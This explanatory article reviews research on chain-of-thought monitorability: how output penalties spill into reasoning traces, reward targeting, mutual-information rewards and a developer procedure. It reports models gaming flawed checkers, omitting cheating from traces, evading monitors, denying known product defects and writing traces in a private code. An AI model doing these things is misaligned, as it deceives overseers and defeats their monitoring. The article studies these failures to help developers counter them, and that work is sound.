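*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that grading only the output can change the trace. One is parametric spillover, in which a habit learned in the output can spread to the trace because the same weights produce both. Suppose a model answers 10 to Ana's problem and explains its answer, and a grader deducts 1 point if the explanation mentions the careless checker. The model can learn to leave the checker out of its trace as well as its explanation.

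Conditional spillover happens because the trace is in the model's input when it writes the explanation. Suppose the explanation mentions the checker 50% of the time after a trace that discusses it, and 10% of the time after a trace that doesn't. If every answer passes and earns 1, minus a penalty of 1 when the explanation mentions the checker, the average reward is 0.5 with the first trace and 0.9 with the second. Training then favours the trace that doesn't discuss the checker, even though neither trace was in the grader's input.

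The paper proposes a remedy for each. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the change to the weights is proportional to:

(R + P) × [ ∇ ln π(z) + ∇ ln π(o | z) ]

Here z is the trace, o is the output, R is the reward for the task and P is the penalty, which is negative or zero. π is the probability the model gives to a text, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to make that text more likely. The remedy for conditional spillover, called reward targeting, removes the penalty from the part that trains the trace:

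R × ∇ ln π(z) + (R + P) × ∇ ln π(o | z)

In the example, both traces now earn an average of 1, so training has no reason to favour the silent one.

The remedy for parametric spillover is to have one model write the trace and another write the output, an arrangement called "mind and face". This doesn't stop conditional spillover, because the model writing the trace still gets more reward when the trace leads to a clean explanation. An earlier research note, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, found that penalising the word "detector" in outputs could make it disappear from traces altogether. The note adds that using two models didn't fully prevent spillover.

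The later paper tested the remedies on Qwen models in three settings, averaging ten runs for each type of training.

| Task | Penalised in the output | Effect on the trace | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer stored in the script that checks it (8 billion parameters) | The word "verifier", or talk of reading the script | Fewer mentions of reading the script, though the model still took the answer from it | No spillover, and the reward stayed high |
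| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial (14 billion) | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it came back, at the same reward |
| Answering questions with a leaked answer (4 billion) | Any mention of the leak | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the leak | Mentions stayed near their usual level, but the reward fell almost to 0 |

According to the abstract, the remedies improve on ordinary training in both monitorability and task performance, but on the leaked-answer task, applying even one remedy at a time lowered the reward. The polynomial result is also weak evidence of obfuscation. The prompt included examples that used the product rule, which doesn't require the expanded derivative, so the model may have changed its method and shown the new one accurately.

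These experiments penalised disclosures, and none graded steps for correctness. If a grader marks "4 × 3 = £12" wrong in the answer's written solution because the model misread the price, the model may just learn to read prices properly in its reasoning trace too. Grading the solution in the answer therefore seems fairly safe for arithmetic, but much less safe for admissions of cheating.

### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

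A developer can also reward traces for being informative. Anwar and colleagues do this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt x, trace z and output o, it is the average value of:

log₂ [ π(o | x, z) / π(o | x) ]

The fraction is the probability of the output after that trace, divided by the output's average probability across all the traces the model might have written.

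Suppose a model answers £12 honestly half the time and cheats by answering 10 the other half. If the trace always states which it will do, each output has a probability of 1 after its trace and 0.5 overall, so the mutual information between trace and output is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. If the trace is the same paragraph every time, the mutual information is 0. If the trace names the answer the model then gives 90% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

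To turn this into a reward without needing labels for which attempts were cheating, Anwar and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each problem. They calculated the probability of each output after its own trace and after the other 15. An attempt got a higher reward when its output was much more likely after its own trace than after the average trace.

A monitor usually has to judge something narrower than the exact output, such as whether the model cheated. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the trace can raise the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the trace and whether the model cheated, calculated with natural logarithms. If I is 0.02, the trace can add at most 20 percentage points. Mutual information between the trace and the whole output is necessary for any gain but doesn't guarantee one, because a trace could reveal the layout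 of a program and nothing about whether it cheats.

They tested the reward in three tasks, each with a flaw to exploit. In the Python task, the reward depended on two visible tests, and a hidden third test exposed programs written only to pass those two. The mathematics task used the checker that accepted negative numbers. In the third task, models translated theorems into the formal language Lean, and the checker tested only whether the result compiled. The model received the "monitor" reward in the table for traces that a monitor judged honest.

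| Task | Rewards | Cheating | Genuine success | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% |
| Python | Task, monitor | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% |
| Python | Task, monitor, mutual information | 11.9% | 71.2% | 88.9% |
| Mathematics | Task | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor, mutual information | 1.3% | 19.0% | 94.3% |
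| Lean | Task | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Lean | Task, monitor | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Lean | Task, monitor, mutual information | 25.8% | 23.3% | 51.2% |

Adding mutual information greatly reduced cheating in all three tasks. In one mathematics problem, a model trained without it reasoned that half of a snowball would remain and then answered −50. A model trained with it reached the same wrong conclusion but answered 1/2, which matched its reasoning.

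The monitor was less accurate than it would have been if it had called every attempt honest. Its accuracy was 94.3% on the mathematics problems and 51.2% in Lean, while calling every attempt honest would have been right 98.7% and about 74% of the time, respectively. The table therefore shows that models cheated less, but not that a monitor could catch the cheating that remained.

When Anwar and colleagues replaced the mutual-information reward with one that used the true labels to reward traces the monitor judged correctly, genuine success was higher, at 79.3% in Python, 25.6% in mathematics and 31.9% in Lean. The mutual-information reward also needed careful tuning. When it was too strong, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote very simple traces and outputs that often contained no working code.

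A more serious problem is that the reward uses the model's own probabilities, so a private code counts as informative. In another experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model had to solve equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. With the mutual-information reward, one of five runs produced traces in a kind of code. That run had by far the highest mutual information but got the equations wrong. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the reward with another model's probabilities, which would be low for text the other model couldn't interpret, but they haven't tried it.

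### Monitorability as a separate stage of training

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues use mutual information in a separate training stage, with no rewards for solving the task or satisfying a monitor. They cap each trace's reward at the 75th percentile for its prompt to concentrate training on the least informative traces. They also penalise changes in the outputs that follow a given trace, which discourages the model from giving ordinary words a private meaning.

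They first tried to repair GPT-OSS-120B after a length penalty had shortened its traces. Another model rated how completely and clearly each trace explained the output. Training on science questions recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on similar questions, 42% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and 24% on AIME mathematics problems. The traces kept 73% to 82% of the reduction in length. Starting from a less compressed version recovered up to 79%, on MMLU-Pro, where the traces kept only 35% of the reduction. The gains shrank as the questions became less like those used in training. The abstract's claim to have recovered "most or all" of the loss is generous for this model.

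They also worked with a 7-billion-parameter coding model that had learned to evade a monitor, and a version of GPT-OSS-120B that played a customer-support agent. Haskins and colleagues (2026) had devised the support agent's training, which used documents to teach it to conceal product defects and then told it about a monitor. None of the documents contained an example of obfuscated reasoning.

| Measure | Before | After |
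|---|---|---|
| Coding model: attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding model: correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Coding model: cheating the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding model: false alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Support agent: denials of a known defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support agent: denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

These results show that the remaining misbehaviour became easier to detect, which the earlier accuracy figures had not settled. However, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the coding model's cheating.

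Much of the improvement came from a change in behaviour. When Anwar and colleagues had the original coding model write programs from the retrained model's traces, it got 47.6% right, compared with 12.0% from its own traces. So the retrained model had mostly learned to write traces that led to honest solutions, and only partly to disclose its cheating. That's good for users, but it depends on the model already being able to solve the problem honestly.

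The method also helped a model that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three safety benchmarks, a monitor's accuracy at predicting whether a small DeepSeek model's response would be safe rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. (This measure gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight.)

The training didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on science, general knowledge or mathematics questions, but it made traces longer. On science questions, the undamaged GPT-OSS-120B's typical trace grew from 881 to 1,269 tokens, while its monitorability rating rose only from 3.79 to 3.84 out of 4. Its developers would probably not think such a small gain justified the longer traces. It is also not known whether the gains would survive further training or renewed pressure from a monitor.

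### Whether a trained trace is still evidence

A trace can remain evidence after training if the model can earn the reward only by making the trace match what it does. A reward for looking innocent doesn't meet this condition because, as Baker and colleagues found, a cheating model can earn it by leaving the cheating out of its trace. A reward for traces that lead the monitor to the correct verdict does better, but the developer needs to know the correct verdict for each training example. Anwar and colleagues also cite MacDermott and colleagues (2025), who found that directly rewarding monitor accuracy brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

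Mutual information doesn't require such labels, but it measures only how well the trace predicts the output. A trace that reads "I will answer 10" predicts the answer perfectly but omits the careless checker. Mutual information also can't show whether a model that always cheats is open about it, because if the output never varies, the mutual information is 0 even when the trace describes the cheating frankly.

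A more detailed trace can also be hard to interpret. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with the mutual-information reward and counted how often the model mentioned in its traces that it might be under test. The rate rose from 11.8% to 28.1% with one setting and fell to 7.2% with another. Across all the settings, the share of harmful requests the model carried out fell from 34.2% to between 5% and 12%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the training had exposed suspicions the model already had or had made it more suspicious.

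Improvement on whatever reward a developer uses is weak evidence that the traces have become more informative. Stronger evidence would come from a monitor that had no part in the training, or from swapping traces between the old and new models.

### A procedure for developers

A developer who wants step feedback could combine these policies as follows. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the advice on which steps to grade relies partly on inference.

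1. **Decide whether step feedback is needed.** Outcome rewards are enough if the model is improving and only the answer matters. If it fails every attempt, consider training on a replacement for the wrong step, as InT does, which doesn't require scoring the trace.

2. **Grade a solution in the answer if possible.** Ask the model to set out its working for the user, and mark the steps there. If the grader also penalises anything besides mistakes, use reward targeting to keep that penalty from training the trace.

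3. **If the trace itself needs grades, choose the steps narrowly.** Grade calculations and statements of fact that the answer depends on and that someone can check. Leave out plans, doubts, comments about the grader and mistakes that the model later corrected. A step that is left out should have no effect on the reward, whereas a score of 0 would discourage the model from writing it.

4. **Hide the rest from the grader.** A separate program can select the steps and pass on only those. If it works, adding a remark about the careless checker to a finished trace won't change the reward.

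5. **Fix the task when a trace reveals cheating.** Repair the checker, and don't penalise the sentence that exposed the flaw. Removing only the flagged attempts from training isn't a safe alternative, because undisclosed cheating would still earn its reward.

6. **Measure disclosure separately from cheating.** Before training, build tasks in which cheating can be identified without reading the trace. Run them at regular intervals, and record how much cheating the monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm. With about 80 known cases of cheating from each version of the model, a developer has a good chance of noticing a fall in detection from 80% to 60%. The rare disclosures that worried Redwood Research need much larger samples.

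7. **Set the stopping rules in advance.** Pause if detection falls below the agreed limit, if step scores rise while correct answers don't, or if traces suddenly become much shorter. Then return to the last version that passed and remove the step grades before continuing. Training the traces until the same monitor approves of them again would restore the score, but the developer would need a new monitor to find out whether it had restored anything else.
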